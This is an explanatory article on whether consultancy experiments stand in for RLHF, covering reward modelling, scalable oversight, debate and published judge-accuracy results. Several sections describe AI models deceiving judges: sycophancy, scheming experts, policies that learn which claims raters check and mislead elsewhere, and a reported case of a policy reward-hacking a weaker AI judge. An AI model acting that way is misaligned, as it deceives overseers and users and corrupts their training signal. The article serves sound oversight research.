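# Reinforcement learning from human feedback as consultancy: one advocate, one judge

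## How preference training, consultancy and debate work

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training language models on people's judgments of the models' responses. It became widely known at the end of 2022, when OpenAI said it had trained ChatGPT this way, and leading developers have used it extensively since. Consultancy is an experimental procedure in which one expert tries to convince a less informed judge that an answer is right. Researchers who study debate, where two experts argue for opposing answers, use consultancy as a stand-in for RLHF. How well it represents RLHF matters in practice because a consultancy experiment is cheap and the judge's errors are easy to count, whereas the wrong answers that people approved during an assistant's training are hard to count.

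### From human comparisons to a trained policy

Language models are first trained to continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model with no further training. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplied George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Developers therefore fine-tune such models on example questions with good answers, so that they respond as an assistant would, before applying RLHF.

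The developer collects a set of prompts and samples two or more responses to each. The responses differ because the model draws each word at random from a probability distribution. A rater, a person who scores or compares responses to produce training data, then reads them and marks which one is better. The later steps have no other information about which response is better. A false statement in the better-looking response therefore affects the data only if the rater noticed it and counted it against the response.

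Training needs far more judgments than people can supply, so the developer next trains a second model, the reward model, to predict what raters would choose. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new output layer that produces a single number, the score r. The standard way to connect scores with choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which comes from the statistics of paired comparisons. For two responses A and B to the same prompt, it reads:

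P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 0.73, which means the model predicts that raters will pick A in about 73 of 100 comparisons. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, since only the difference counts. A score therefore has meaning only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt, and a bad answer can score highest if the others are worse.

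The developer fits the reward model by maximizing the probability it gives to the choices raters actually made. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of that probability for each choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B. Picking B also leads to a larger adjustment, which raises B's score relative to A's.

In the last step the reward model takes the rater's place. The model in training, which researchers call the policy (a rule for producing responses), answers a fresh set of prompts. The reward model scores each complete response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Left alone, this process tends to overshoot. The reward model only approximates the raters, and the approximation is worst for responses unlike the ones they compared, so a policy that drifts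 far enough can find text that scores well and reads badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for leaving the starting point:

maximise: average score − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. In the ideal solution, if one response scores a point above another, its odds relative to the other rise by a factor of e^(1/β) from their starting value. The factor is about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 7.4 when β is 0.5. The penalty limits the shift toward higher-scoring responses but does not reverse it, so the policy still produces more of whatever raters systematically reward.

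Preference training can require only modest amounts of data. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method became the template, used roughly 10,000 examples for the initial fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. Some later methods, the best known being direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and update the policy directly from the preference pairs. "Preference training" covers all of these methods, with RLHF as the main case.

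In RLHF, only the rater checks an answer against the facts. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF will train models to sound truthful, whether or not they are.

### Debate and assigned consultancy

That worry grows as models come to know more than the people who rate them. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising systems that know more than the supervisor, and most proposals for it use the AI's abilities to help the supervisor. One such proposal is debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues introduced in 2018. Two equally capable experts argue for opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than either decides between them. Each expert has a motive to expose the other's false claims. The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If so,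 the best way to win is to argue for the truth, and a system trained to win debates will learn to do that.

In the version that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge reads a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and gives a probability for each. The two debaters write their opening statements without seeing each other's. The judge and debaters then take turns. On each turn, the judge can ask questions or say what remains unproven, and updates the probabilities. After every round, the judge either stops, which makes the current probabilities final, or takes a small penalty to continue.

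A judge's score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability they placed on the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who asks for two extra rounds scores −0.42 if they end 80% sure of the right answer and −2.42 if they end 80% sure of the wrong one. Under this rule, the judge's best policy is to report honest probabilities, and confident mistakes are penalized heavily. A debater's score is the logarithm of the probability that the judge finally places on that debater's own answer. This score doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, so any incentive to argue truthfully has to come from the opponent.

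In consultancy, a single expert, the consultant, argues to the judge without an opponent. As in debate, the judge can ask questions and decides when to stop. In assigned consultancy, the experimenters give the consultant an answer to defend, which is wrong half the time. In open consultancy, a later variant, the consultant chooses the answer. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's length limits so that a round of consultancy allowed as much argument as a round of debate.

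The split is even so that a judge who always sided with the consultant would be right 50% of the time, as would a judge who never did. Accuracy above 50% must therefore come from telling good cases from bad ones, or from knowing something about the question beforehand. The even split also gives the judge the same baseline in both procedures.

Neither procedure requires people. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used language models in every role, with judges no more capable than the experts. They ran each consultancy question twice, with the consultant defending the right answer once and the wrong answer once, whereas Michael and colleagues had assigned the answer at random.

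### The QuALITY reading questions

An experiment of this kind needs an expert who knows more than the judge and an answer key for marking the judge's verdicts. Most of the studies get both from QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long texts, which the experts read and the judge usually does not.

Michael and colleagues used science fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, averaging about 27,700 characters. Because the events are invented, general knowledge is nearly useless to the judge. In 91% of debates, the judges' opening probabilities lay between 45% and 55%. The questions come from the hard subset of a dataset. The dataset's makers selected questions that most readers got wrong when they had only 45 seconds with the story, but that everyone with unlimited time got right. Michael and colleagues also kept only questions that needed more than a sentence or two of context,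 since a single quotation could otherwise settle the matter. From each question's four original options, they kept the right answer and the wrong one that careful readers had most often marked as the best distractor.

The judge sees the story directly only through verified quotes. A debater may write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 quoted from the story, and the software highlights any exact match with the original text. An expert can therefore choose quotes misleadingly, or surround them with false claims about the plot, but cannot invent a verified quote. Two debaters together can reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story per round.

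In this set-up the judge lacks information, and might do perfectly well alone with access to the whole story. Because this is a special case of being less expert, Kenton and colleagues added tasks in which judge and experts see the same material, including school mathematics problems, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions. In these tasks, any advantage the experts have comes from skill.

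### Sycophancy and convincing error

Sycophancy means favouring what the user believes or wants to hear over what is true. Lambert's definition includes flattery as well as excessive agreement. Lambert traces the problem to the raters, because people like agreement and developers' instructions to raters seldom mention it. A convincing error is a wrong answer presented so that a judge or rater accepts it. The two often overlap, so people confuse them, but they depend on different facts about the listener.

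If a student asks an assistant to check a proof and adds that it is surely correct, a sycophantic assistant approves it. The same assistant would have found fault with the proof if the student had voiced doubts. Matching the student's belief takes no great skill at argument. A rater with no opinion might ask for a sorting program, try it on two short lists, see both come out in order and approve the program. If it fails on lists with repeated entries, the rater has approved a convincing error. A QuALITY consultant produces the same kind of error by quoting a real sentence whose meaning depends on a paragraph the judge never sees.

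Sycophancy and convincing error also need different tests. To detect sycophancy, an experimenter keeps the question fixed, changes the opinion that the user states, and checks whether the answer changes. To detect convincing error, the experimenter needs an answer key to measure how often people accept wrong answers. A single response can be both sycophantic and convincingly wrong, as when a rater accepts a false answer because they already believed it.

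### How much of training still rests on human preferences

In 2022, human preferences were central to turning a raw model into an assistant. They are now one source of reward among several. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of reinforcement learning in post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. These use human feedback, verifiable rewards and rubrics. Verifiable rewards come from an automatic check, such as comparing a mathematical result with the known solution. A rubric lists criteria for a response, and a language model marks each one. Lambert reprints a rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibition. Its criteria range from things anyone could count (exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture) to whether the language "stimulates curiosity".

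Developers mix these sources because each has a weakness. Reward models trained on preferences apply to almost any prompt, as *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) points out, but what they reward can be hard to see. Automatic checks are reliable but cover only tasks with a checkable outcome. The last stage of training for DeepSeek R1, the Chinese reasoning model that popularized verifiable rewards, combined automatic checks on reasoning problems with preference reward models for general requests. Much of the recent growth in post-training has come from reinforcement learning at larger scale, and several 2026 recipes train separate specialist models before merging their skills into one. Preference training has probably shrunk as a share of post-training, but outsiders can't measure by how much because the leading companies don't publish full details.

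People supply a smaller share of the preferences than they used to. In the September 2026 version of the book, Lambert puts the cost of one human preference judgment at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, against less than a cent for a judgment by a strong model. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data are noisy but have little bias, and that the reverse holds for model-made data. Academic work finds that model-made data perform about as well. The leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, which is some evidence that the academic tests miss something.

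Written principles can also guide training. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it at several stages of training. Claude itself draws on the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. The model thus does work that a human rater would otherwise do, and people influence the results earlier, through the document's wording. OpenAI has a comparable public document, the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, reorganises it around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that faithfulness to human intent is "the foundation". OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully meet the new version and that it is still exploring training methods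 for it, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026). A specification only sets a target, so a person or model still has to score responses against it. Lambert says that outsiders do not know how the Spec affects the data OpenAI collects.

Human judgments, and model ratings that imitate them, are still used where no program can check the result. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives creative writing and the design of scientific experiments as examples, and reports that post-training in such areas still relies substantially on expert labels, model ratings or both. Raters also have the least to check an answer against in these areas.

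## How a rater resembles a consultancy judge, and where the two differ

A rater who cannot check an answer has to go by how well the response makes its case. Consultancy deliberately puts a judge in that position. Michael and colleagues, who introduced it in 2023, called it a "worst-case variant" of RLHF. Their argument starts from a shared setup, in which a non-expert deals with one expert whose word they can't rely on, with no second expert to object. The expert in RLHF may become dishonest as a side effect, for instance by learning to agree with whoever is asking, whereas experimenters in consultancy ask for dishonesty outright by giving the consultant a wrong answer to defend.

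Michael and colleagues also named two differences. A consultant with the wrong answer is explicitly trying to deceive the judge, but nobody tells a model in RLHF to deceive. And the consultant is wrong exactly half the time, while a model trained with RLHF may be wrong less often.

Later papers kept the comparison but described it differently. Kenton and colleagues wrote in 2024 that consultancy simulates a worst case in which "human feedback can't distinguish correct/incorrect answers". This worst case concerns the judge, whereas the earlier one concerned the expert. A judge who couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones would score 50% in assigned consultancy, and judges in the published experiments mostly do better. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) repeated the worst-case description and also called consultancy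 a "simplified version of the oversight process" in RLHF, because it tests whether a supervisor can evaluate arguments without critiques or competing claims. In a later talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael called it "the stand in for RLHF".

The wording matters because the error rate of consultancy judges is an upper limit on raters' error rate if consultancy is a worst case, but only an estimate of it if consultancy is a stand-in. Assigned consultancy probably provides neither, because it differs from RLHF in who chooses the answer, who checks it and what earns reward.

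### The comparison feature by feature

| | Assigned consultancy | Open consultancy | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the answer | The experimenters | The expert | The policy |
| How often it is wrong | Half the time, by design | Depends on the expert and its training | Depends on the policy and its training |
| Can the judge ask questions? | Yes in the original version, no in some later ones | Not in the original version | Usually not |
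| What earns reward | The judge's confidence in the assigned answer | The judge's confidence in the chosen answer | The reward model's score for the whole response |
| What the judge can check | Quotes the expert selects or, in some tasks, everything the expert sees | Varies with the task | The response, plus whatever the rater has the time and skill to look up |
| Does the scorer already know the answer? | Rarely, by design | Assumed not | Sometimes |

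A consultancy judge knows that the consultant will be wrong half the time, whereas a rater doesn't know how often a model in training will be wrong. Judges don't always use this information. Arnesen and colleagues found that an off-the-shelf GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was wrong in half the sessions. They fine-tuned the judge on human verdicts to bring its confidence closer to the real odds.

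A rater is in nearly the opposite position from a consultancy judge, because agreeing with the model is usually safe if it is right about most of what people ask. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias* that assigned consultancy can't capture this situation, since a judge who always defers to the consultant has low accuracy. If a model is right 90% of the time, a rater who approves everything is also right 90% of the time, but the resulting data don't identify the wrong 10%.

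Another difference is that Michael and colleagues' judges could question the consultant. The consultant also saw the judge's current probabilities after each turn and could adjust the argument if the judge was doubtful. In RLHF, the policy finishes its response before anyone reads it, and adapts to raters only through training. Michael and colleagues describe RLHF as a single turn with a reward model that can't reply.

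It isn't clear whether questions help the judge. Michael and colleagues found cases where careful interrogation drew out evidence that a dishonest consultant was hiding. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, found the opposite tendency. They represented RLHF with a protocol they call Propaganda instead of consultancy. In Propaganda, the judge reads one argument for one side and reports a probability, with no exchange. They measured how much better an expert does by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. This advantage was smaller in consultancy than in Propaganda, and they suspect that the exchange lets the consultant "gaslight" the judge. The test used 100 school mathematics questions and a single small judge model, GPT-4o-mini, so it is weak evidence about people. Elasky and colleagues found no significant effect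 of judge questions on accuracy in a preliminary test with a larger model, and dropped them. Arnesen and colleagues also left them out. A consultancy without questions is closer to how raters work, whatever effect questions have on accuracy.

An RLHF response may also contain very little advocacy. Elasky and colleagues say that the closest match to a model used directly as a reward model is "opening-only consultancy", where the judge sees the problem and the proposed answer but no further argument for it. In their coding tasks the answer is a program, so the judge gets no argument beyond the program itself, whereas a QuALITY consultant's case consists entirely of argument and quotation. Many assistant responses fall between the two, because they embed the answer in an explanation that also argues for it.

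How closely a rater resembles a consultancy judge in what they can check depends on the task. A rater sees the whole response and can often run the code or look up the claim, so they are usually limited by time and skill. This is closer to Kenton and colleagues' mathematics and science tasks than to QuALITY, where the judge depends on the expert's quotes. The QuALITY set-up fits better when a rater judges a summary of a long document they haven't read, or a coding agent's report on work they didn't watch.

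Consultancy judges have the advantage of feedback. Michael and colleagues showed them the correct answer after each session so that they could learn from being fooled. The aim was to get judges as close to their best as limited data allowed, and the researchers note that such feedback won't necessarily be available in a deployed system. A rater working on questions without known answers can approve the same kind of convincing error for months without finding out.

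The last difference is that in most consultancy experiments, researchers instruct a person or a model to persuade the judge but don't train them to. Arnesen and colleagues did train their consultant. They sampled pairs of speeches from a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, recorded the judge's confidence after each speech, and trained the model towards the more convincing one. To convert confidence into preference, they multiplied the difference in confidence by 10, so that ten percentage points counted as one point of score, and then applied the Bradley–Terry formula.

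However, both speeches in a pair defended the same answer, so the consultant could learn how to argue for its assigned answer but not which answer to give. RLHF can teach both, because the competing responses can contain different answers and training favours whichever answer raters approve of.

### Raters in training and users afterwards

A user may also face a single persuasive model. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, place consultancy at deployment, where someone has to decide whether to accept one model's answer. They distinguish this from oversight meant to produce a training signal. They have a good case when it comes to asking questions, because a user can challenge a premise or ask for an example and the model will reply. In that respect, users resemble Michael and colleagues' judges more than raters do.

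Mistakes also have different effects in the two settings. A user who accepts a wrong answer bears the consequences of that one answer. A rater's verdict helps train the reward model, along with thousands of others. The other verdicts will mostly cancel out a random mistake, but if many raters make the same mistake, the policy learns to produce the answers that cause it, and every later user may receive them.

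The rater may also misjudge what the user wanted. In much of RLHF, according to Julian Michael's talk, one person gives an instruction, the model acts on it, and a third party judges the result without knowing what the first person had in mind. Consultancy doesn't have this problem, because the question and its two possible answers are fixed and the judge only has to find the right one.

Zhang and colleagues propose that users accept a claim based only on checks with a known chance of exposing an error. In their example, a conference organizer wants to know whether a schedule has conflicts. Suppose the schedule has to meet 20 requirements and violates one. Checking one requirement at random misses the violation with probability 19/20. If the organizer picks at random from all 20 each time, the chance that 45 checks all miss it is just under 10%. The model's skill at arguing doesn't change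 that figure, which limits how convincing a false claim can be, but only in tasks that break down into checks of this kind and only if the person carries them out correctly.

### Letting the expert choose the answer

Roger (2024) argued in *Open consultancy* that letting an expert choose what to argue for can work even if the expert might be hostile, provided that training rewards it for being as convincing as possible. The experts Roger had in mind were AI systems that know more than people do and may be scheming, meaning that they may pursue hidden aims while appearing cooperative.

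In training for open consultancy, the expert picks one side of a two-sided question, writes a justification, and receives as its reward the judge's estimate of how likely that side is to be correct. Training for assigned consultancy would differ only in that the side would be chosen at random. After training, the judge in assigned consultancy still hears a case for a random side and decides, whereas in open consultancy the judge has no further role and the side the expert picks is the final answer. People use assistants trained with RLHF much as they would use the expert in open consultancy, since no rater is involved when a user asks a question.

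Roger called open consultancy "almost regular instruction-tuning RLHF". When a question needs a justification, a high score from the reward model is close to a judgment that the response is convincing. Roger listed two ways RLHF differs from open consultancy.

Reward models usually score more than how convincing a response is. They also score its tone, format, length and usefulness, to the extent that raters cared about them. These qualities sometimes favor the true answer, but not always. For example, the honest answer to a medical question may be that the evidence is mixed, while a false answer is short, definite and easy to act on. A rater who finds both equally believable may still prefer the false one.

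The other difference is that a reward model may already have learned the true answer, since its training may have included correct answers to similar questions. It can then give a low score to a falsehood that would have fooled a rater. Michael and colleagues saw a similar possibility as a flaw in their experiment, because an AI judge might have been trained on the Project Gutenberg stories and ignore the arguments. For someone training an assistant, this knowledge is a safeguard, but it doesn't help with questions whose answers the model hasn't learned, which are the main concern of scalable oversight.

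Other researchers have since used "open consultancy" more loosely. Recchia and colleagues explain that Roger's definition includes training the expert to convince, while Kenton and colleagues' 2024 version doesn't require it. Kenton and colleagues reused their existing assigned consultancies, keeping those in which the assigned answer matched the one the consultant model gave when asked directly. This tests what happens when a model argues for an answer it would have given anyway. It can't show whether rewarding a model for persuasion would change its answers, which was the point of Roger's proposal and is the main worry about RLHF.

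### When approval favours the true answer

Take a question with one true and one false answer. Let T be the convincingness of the true answer, which is the probability that the judge accepts it after hearing the best case the expert can make for it. Let F be the same probability for the false answer. If the expert argues for the truth in a fraction q of cases, its average reward is:

qT + (1 − q)F = F + q(T − F)

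Training pushes the expert towards always telling the truth when T is greater than F, because reward then rises with q, and towards never telling it when F is greater. If the two are equal, a hostile expert can give the wrong answer without losing reward. Roger's condition follows: an expert that knows T and F, and cares only about reward, picks the true answer when T exceeds F.

In assigned consultancy the judge is right either by accepting a true answer or by rejecting a false one, and each case comes up half the time. The judge's accuracy is therefore:

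½T + ½(1 − F) = ½ + ½(T − F)

The same difference appears in both formulas. Its size determines the judge's accuracy in assigned consultancy, but in open consultancy only its sign affects what the expert argues for.

Suppose a consultant convinces the judge 80% of the time when arguing for the true side and 60% of the time when arguing for the false side. In assigned consultancy, the judge is right only 60% of the time. An open consultant who knows these figures always argues for the truth, and the judge accepts 80% of its answers. Under Roger's rule, which takes the consultant's choice as final, all of the answers are correct.

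Now suppose the judge accepts true answers 50% of the time and false ones 70% of the time. Accuracy in assigned consultancy falls to 40%, worse than tossing a coin. Yet the label "worst case" is misleading, because an assigned consultant defends a false answer only half the time, so the judge accepts a falsehood in 35% of sessions. The open consultant is always wrong in this case, so the judge accepts a falsehood in 70% of sessions. Assigned consultancy forces the expert to defend the right answer half the time, and nothing in RLHF does the same.

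Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues use the first pair of figures, 0.8 and 0.6, to illustrate the "agent score difference", log T − log F, which here is about 0.29. It is positive exactly when Roger's condition holds, and they propose it as a general measure of oversight methods in place of judge accuracy. One of their reasons is that a method with no oversight at all can score well on accuracy. If the expert is a present-day model that usually tells the truth, a judge who believes everything will be right very often. In their own trial, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer to school mathematics questions over 90% of the time. They object to open consultancy as a baseline on the same grounds, since its results depend heavily on how current models behave, and future models may behave differently.

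RLHF rarely produces a policy that always or never tells the truth, because it penalizes moving away from the starting model. Suppose a policy has two possible responses, one true and one false, and gives the true one 90% of the time before RLHF. Let each response's score be its probability of acceptance, with T = 0.5 for the true one and F = 0.7 for the false one. If β, the weight on the penalty, is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a true response by e^−2, and the policy ends up truthful about 55% of the time. Halving β to 0.05 lowers that to about 14%. In both cases, training makes the policy less truthful, as Roger's condition predicts.

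The condition applies to each question separately. Suppose that T is 90% and F is 55% on three quarters of questions, and that T is 50% and F is 75% on the remaining quarter. The averages are again 80% and 60%, and a judge in assigned consultancy would again be right 60% of the time. But an open consultant who can tell the two kinds of question apart will lie on the second kind, a quarter of the total. An experimenter who measured only the averages would not detect this.

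### Random and predictable mistakes

How far a policy can exploit such questions depends on how well it can predict the judge. Roger's first toy model assumes the judge's mistakes are unpredictable. It measures convincingness as a score on an open-ended scale, not as a probability. The scores for the true and false answers follow normal distributions centred on ε and −ε, with the same spread σ. Because σ is much larger than ε, the true answer is slightly more convincing on average, but the false answer often scores higher on a single question.

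Roger assumes that the noise in the two scores is independent, that the expert can't predict it, and that putting the arguments side by side changes neither score. The post calls these assumptions "somewhat unrealistic". In debate, the judge sides with whichever answer scores higher. If ε is a tenth of σ, the higher-scoring answer is true only about 56% of the time. The open consultant does better because it has to choose an answer without knowing the noise, and the true answer has the higher expected score on every question, so the consultant always argues for it.

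The model leaves out how the expert learns of such a small edge, but training could reveal it by averaging many rewards. With the same numbers, the true answer leads by 0.2σ on average. With 1,000 rewards for each kind of answer, the standard error of that difference is about 0.045σ, so the lead shows clearly. Careless raters could therefore still train an honest AI, as long as their carelessness is random.

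Roger's second toy model is closer to what raters face. The expert supports its answer with quotes, but the judge reads only Spanish and understands only a small fraction of them. When the judge can read a quote, it knows for certain which side is right. Otherwise it gives each side 50%. If 2% of quotes are readable, arguing for the truth scores 0.51 on average and arguing for the falsehood scores 0.49. The expert doesn't know that language matters, so the judge seems to it to catch lies at random, and arguing for the truth is always the better choice. The model also describes spot checks in preference training, where the claims a rater happens to check correspond to the quotes in Spanish. Rare checks can be enough to favor the truth if the policy can't predict them.

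But suppose the expert learns about the Spanish. It can then tell the truth when the quote is in Spanish and say anything it likes when it isn't, without losing reward. Preference training gives a policy many chances to learn such patterns, because the policy repeatedly produces responses and is updated on their scores. If raters check dates but seldom check citations, a response that is careful about dates and careless about citations will score as well as one that is careful throughout.

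A judge who trusts too much also causes problems. Roger noted that a judge trained alongside an open consultant could eventually learn to trust it completely. Every answer would then earn full reward, T and F would both equal 1, and training could no longer change the consultant. Roger's remedy is for the judge to score each case as though the side had been assigned at random, even though the consultant chose it. A rater who has come to rely on a good model may find this hard.

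### Khan's objection and Michael's defence

Two debate researchers replied to the post. Akbir Khan, a lead author on another 2024 debate study, objected to treating T and F as properties of the arguments, because how convincing an argument is depends on the procedure in which the judge hears it. In Khan's example, an expert could write a plausible case that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a non-expert who heard only one might accept it, whichever it was. A debate judge has to choose between the two cases, so the probabilities of accepting them add up to 1, whereas in consultancy both might be 90%. Khan saw no reason to expect T to exceed F without an opponent, and thought debate worked mainly because the judge compares the arguments.

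Khan added that assigned consultancy is better than open consultancy when the false answer is the more convincing one, since a scheming expert will exploit every opportunity. The 50% and 70% example is consistent with this, because the assigned judge is right 40% of the time and the open consultant is never right.

Roger conceded that open consultancy would probably work less well than debate for very capable AIs, largely because interactions between arguments often matter. When this starts to matter, and for which tasks, is an empirical question. Roger also acknowledged that the post may have overstated open consultancy's advantage over assigned consultancy, and the post now says "usually" where it first said "always". Roger still thought that one should be able to identify the questions on which the judge has no useful signal and avoid relying on the expert for them.

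That last suggestion is hard to apply in preference training. To find the prompts where false answers win, a developer needs to know which answers are false, and could then reward correctness directly. Khan's point therefore seems the stronger one for RLHF. Roger's derivation still holds, because the formula works with whatever values T and F take under a given procedure, but it gives no reason to expect T to be larger when the task is too hard for the raters.

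Julian Michael defended the 50/50 design as a way to compare methods of supervision, though Michael wouldn't use it to answer questions in practice. Suppose a study compares debate, starting from even odds, with an RLHF model known to be 90% accurate. The judge can score 90% by deferring to the RLHF model, without supervising anything. The gains from supervision would also be harder to see, because a judge who knows that the expert is right 90% of the time has only 0.47 bits of uncertainty left to remove, compared with one full bit for a judge who starts at 50/50.

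Michael also argued that Roger's idea isn't specific to consultancy. In a properly trained debate system, the reward for winning would also shape which answer the model chooses to defend, and the model would then debate that answer against the next most promising one. Open consultancy should therefore be compared with open debate, where the expert also picks its side. Roger agreed. He had not considered debate as a source of reward in this way, and he accepted assigned consultancy as a "debugging baseline" for researchers studying what makes debate work. Michael could imagine consultancy catching up with debate during training, which experiments with assigned answers would never show.

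### The closest match to RLHF

Of the versions of consultancy that researchers have described, RLHF most resembles Roger's, open consultancy with a trained expert and no questions from the judge. RLHF differs in that the reward covers more than correctness, the reward model sometimes has the answer, and raters often compare two responses. Assigned consultancy still helps measure how well a judge tells good cases from bad ones. A 60% score in such an experiment means that T exceeds F by 20 points on average. It doesn't predict how often a model trained on that judge's approval will be wrong, which could be never or a quarter of the time, as in the examples above.

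In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used a baseline for debate that is close to Roger's procedure, with a second model in place of the human judge. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. A policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class wrote solutions to competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct, and the share of favourable votes was the reward. The policy chose its own answers, and the researchers used the answer key only to measure the results.

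The judge could solve about 67% of the held-out problems on its own, and the policy started slightly below that. During training, the policy's accuracy on those problems rose to a peak of about 73%, then fell, while its reward kept rising and the judge's verdicts became less accurate. Early in training, getting the answer right was evidently a good way to win votes, as it should be when T exceeds F. Later the policy found wrong solutions that the judge would accept. F had risen because the policy had learned more about its judge, so comparing T and F before training isn't enough to predict which answers the policy will give at the end. A developer without the experiment's answer key would have seen only the rising reward, not the peak in accuracy.

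## How judges fare against a single advocate

Consultancy experiments let one estimate T and F, the judge's chances of accepting a true and a false answer, for a particular consultant and judge. Most papers report only the judge's accuracy, which in assigned consultancy is ½ + ½(T − F). The consultant's win rate, meaning how often the judge sides with the consultant, supplies a second formula:

consultant's win rate = ½(T + F)

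Accuracy alone can mislead, because T and F can rise together. The judge then accepts many more falsehoods while accuracy stays where it was.

### Human experts and GPT-4 as consultants

Michael and colleagues held 413 sessions in 2023, all with human judges. Nineteen people, most of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team, served as both judges and experts. A person was the consultant in 96 sessions and GPT-4 in 76. The rest were debates, 154 between people and 87 between copies of GPT-4.

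Judges were right in 74% of the human consultancies and 84% of the human debates. The gap is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the researchers added consultancy partway through the project, when the pool of participants had changed. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer convinced the judge 40% of the time, but this figure comes from only about 48 sessions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 54%. Given the overall accuracy, judges must have accepted the right answer about 88% of the time when consultants defended it.

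The judges were also overconfident. Their average score in human consultancy was −1.24, whereas a judge who answered 50/50 and stopped immediately would have scored −1. The penalty for extra rounds explains most of the difference. Even without it, the judges would only have matched the 50/50 score because of their confident mistakes, although they were right three quarters of the time.

GPT-4 was much worse than the students at defending wrong answers. Judges reached the right answer in 87% of the sessions where it defended the wrong one, but in only 74% of those where it defended the right one, so F was 13% and T was 74%. Michael and colleagues suggest that a botched lie gives the judge a strong signal, while an honest consultant can never fully remove the suspicion that it is hiding something. With human consultants, T was 14 points higher and F was 27 points higher, so the stronger advocates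 gained about twice as much on false answers as on true ones. Skill may not fully explain the difference, since OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to be honest and the student debaters had no such training.

Michael and colleagues then read the human consultancies that judges got wrong, about 25 in all. In 52% of them, the judge never obtained the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. False intuitions that the consultant exploited contributed to 24%, and the judge's inattention to 20% (a session could have several causes). Raters usually can't ask questions, so they would find withheld evidence even harder to obtain.

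### Selecting arguments for persuasiveness

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of science fiction stories but had language models argue every case. The main consultant was GPT-4-Turbo with "best-of-16" selection. The model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second copy, prompted to predict what the judge would like, chose the most persuasive. This is an easy way to approximate training on approval. It moves the output towards what the judge likes without changing the model.

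Human judges were right in 78% of consultancies and 88% of debates, while model judges were right in 54% and 76%. With no expert at all, people scored 60% and models 48%. A single advocate helped people a good deal, even though it argued for the wrong answer half the time, but helped models very little. People accepted the advocate's answer 56 percentage points more often when it was right than when it was wrong, compared with only 8 points for models.

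The human figures come from 953 judgments on 47 questions by 21 people, whom the researchers had selected for agreeing with one another and explaining their decisions well. Khan and colleagues examined all 161 wrong judgments. In 74% of the consultancy errors, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. Michael and colleagues found the same main cause. The consultant typically quoted real passages that seemed to support its answer and avoided those that would have refuted it. When the judge asked for contrary evidence, the consultant gave none, as an honest consultant would if there were none to give. In another 14% of the errors, the judge accepted the consultant's answer without any plausible evidence.

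Khan and colleagues also varied how strongly they selected for persuasion, using model judges. As consultants won more often, accuracy fell. Their explanation is that models already trained with RLHF argue well for right answers and badly for wrong ones, so selection has more room to improve the arguments for wrong answers.

Arnesen and colleagues caution that the model judge agreed with the strongest consultants over 90% of the time. By the win-rate formula, T and F then add up to more than 1.8. Since T can't exceed 1, F must be above 0.8 and accuracy below 60%, whatever the consultant does. If the judge agrees every time, accuracy must be 50%, and Khan and colleagues included that end point when they fitted their trend lines. Once a judge accepts nearly every true answer, a more persuasive consultant can only get it to accept more false ones. Accuracy did fall for this judge, but much of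 the fall came from the judge's readiness to agree.

Pooling several verdicts in consultancy made human judges more accurate, but not model judges. When Khan and colleagues took the majority of several verdicts from the same model, accuracy rose by four points in debate but fell by up to half a point in consultancy. Combining different people's verdicts improved accuracy in every procedure, by up to 10%. Voting removes only random mistakes. A developer who pays for several human raters per response should get some benefit, but sampling the same AI judge several times may bring none.

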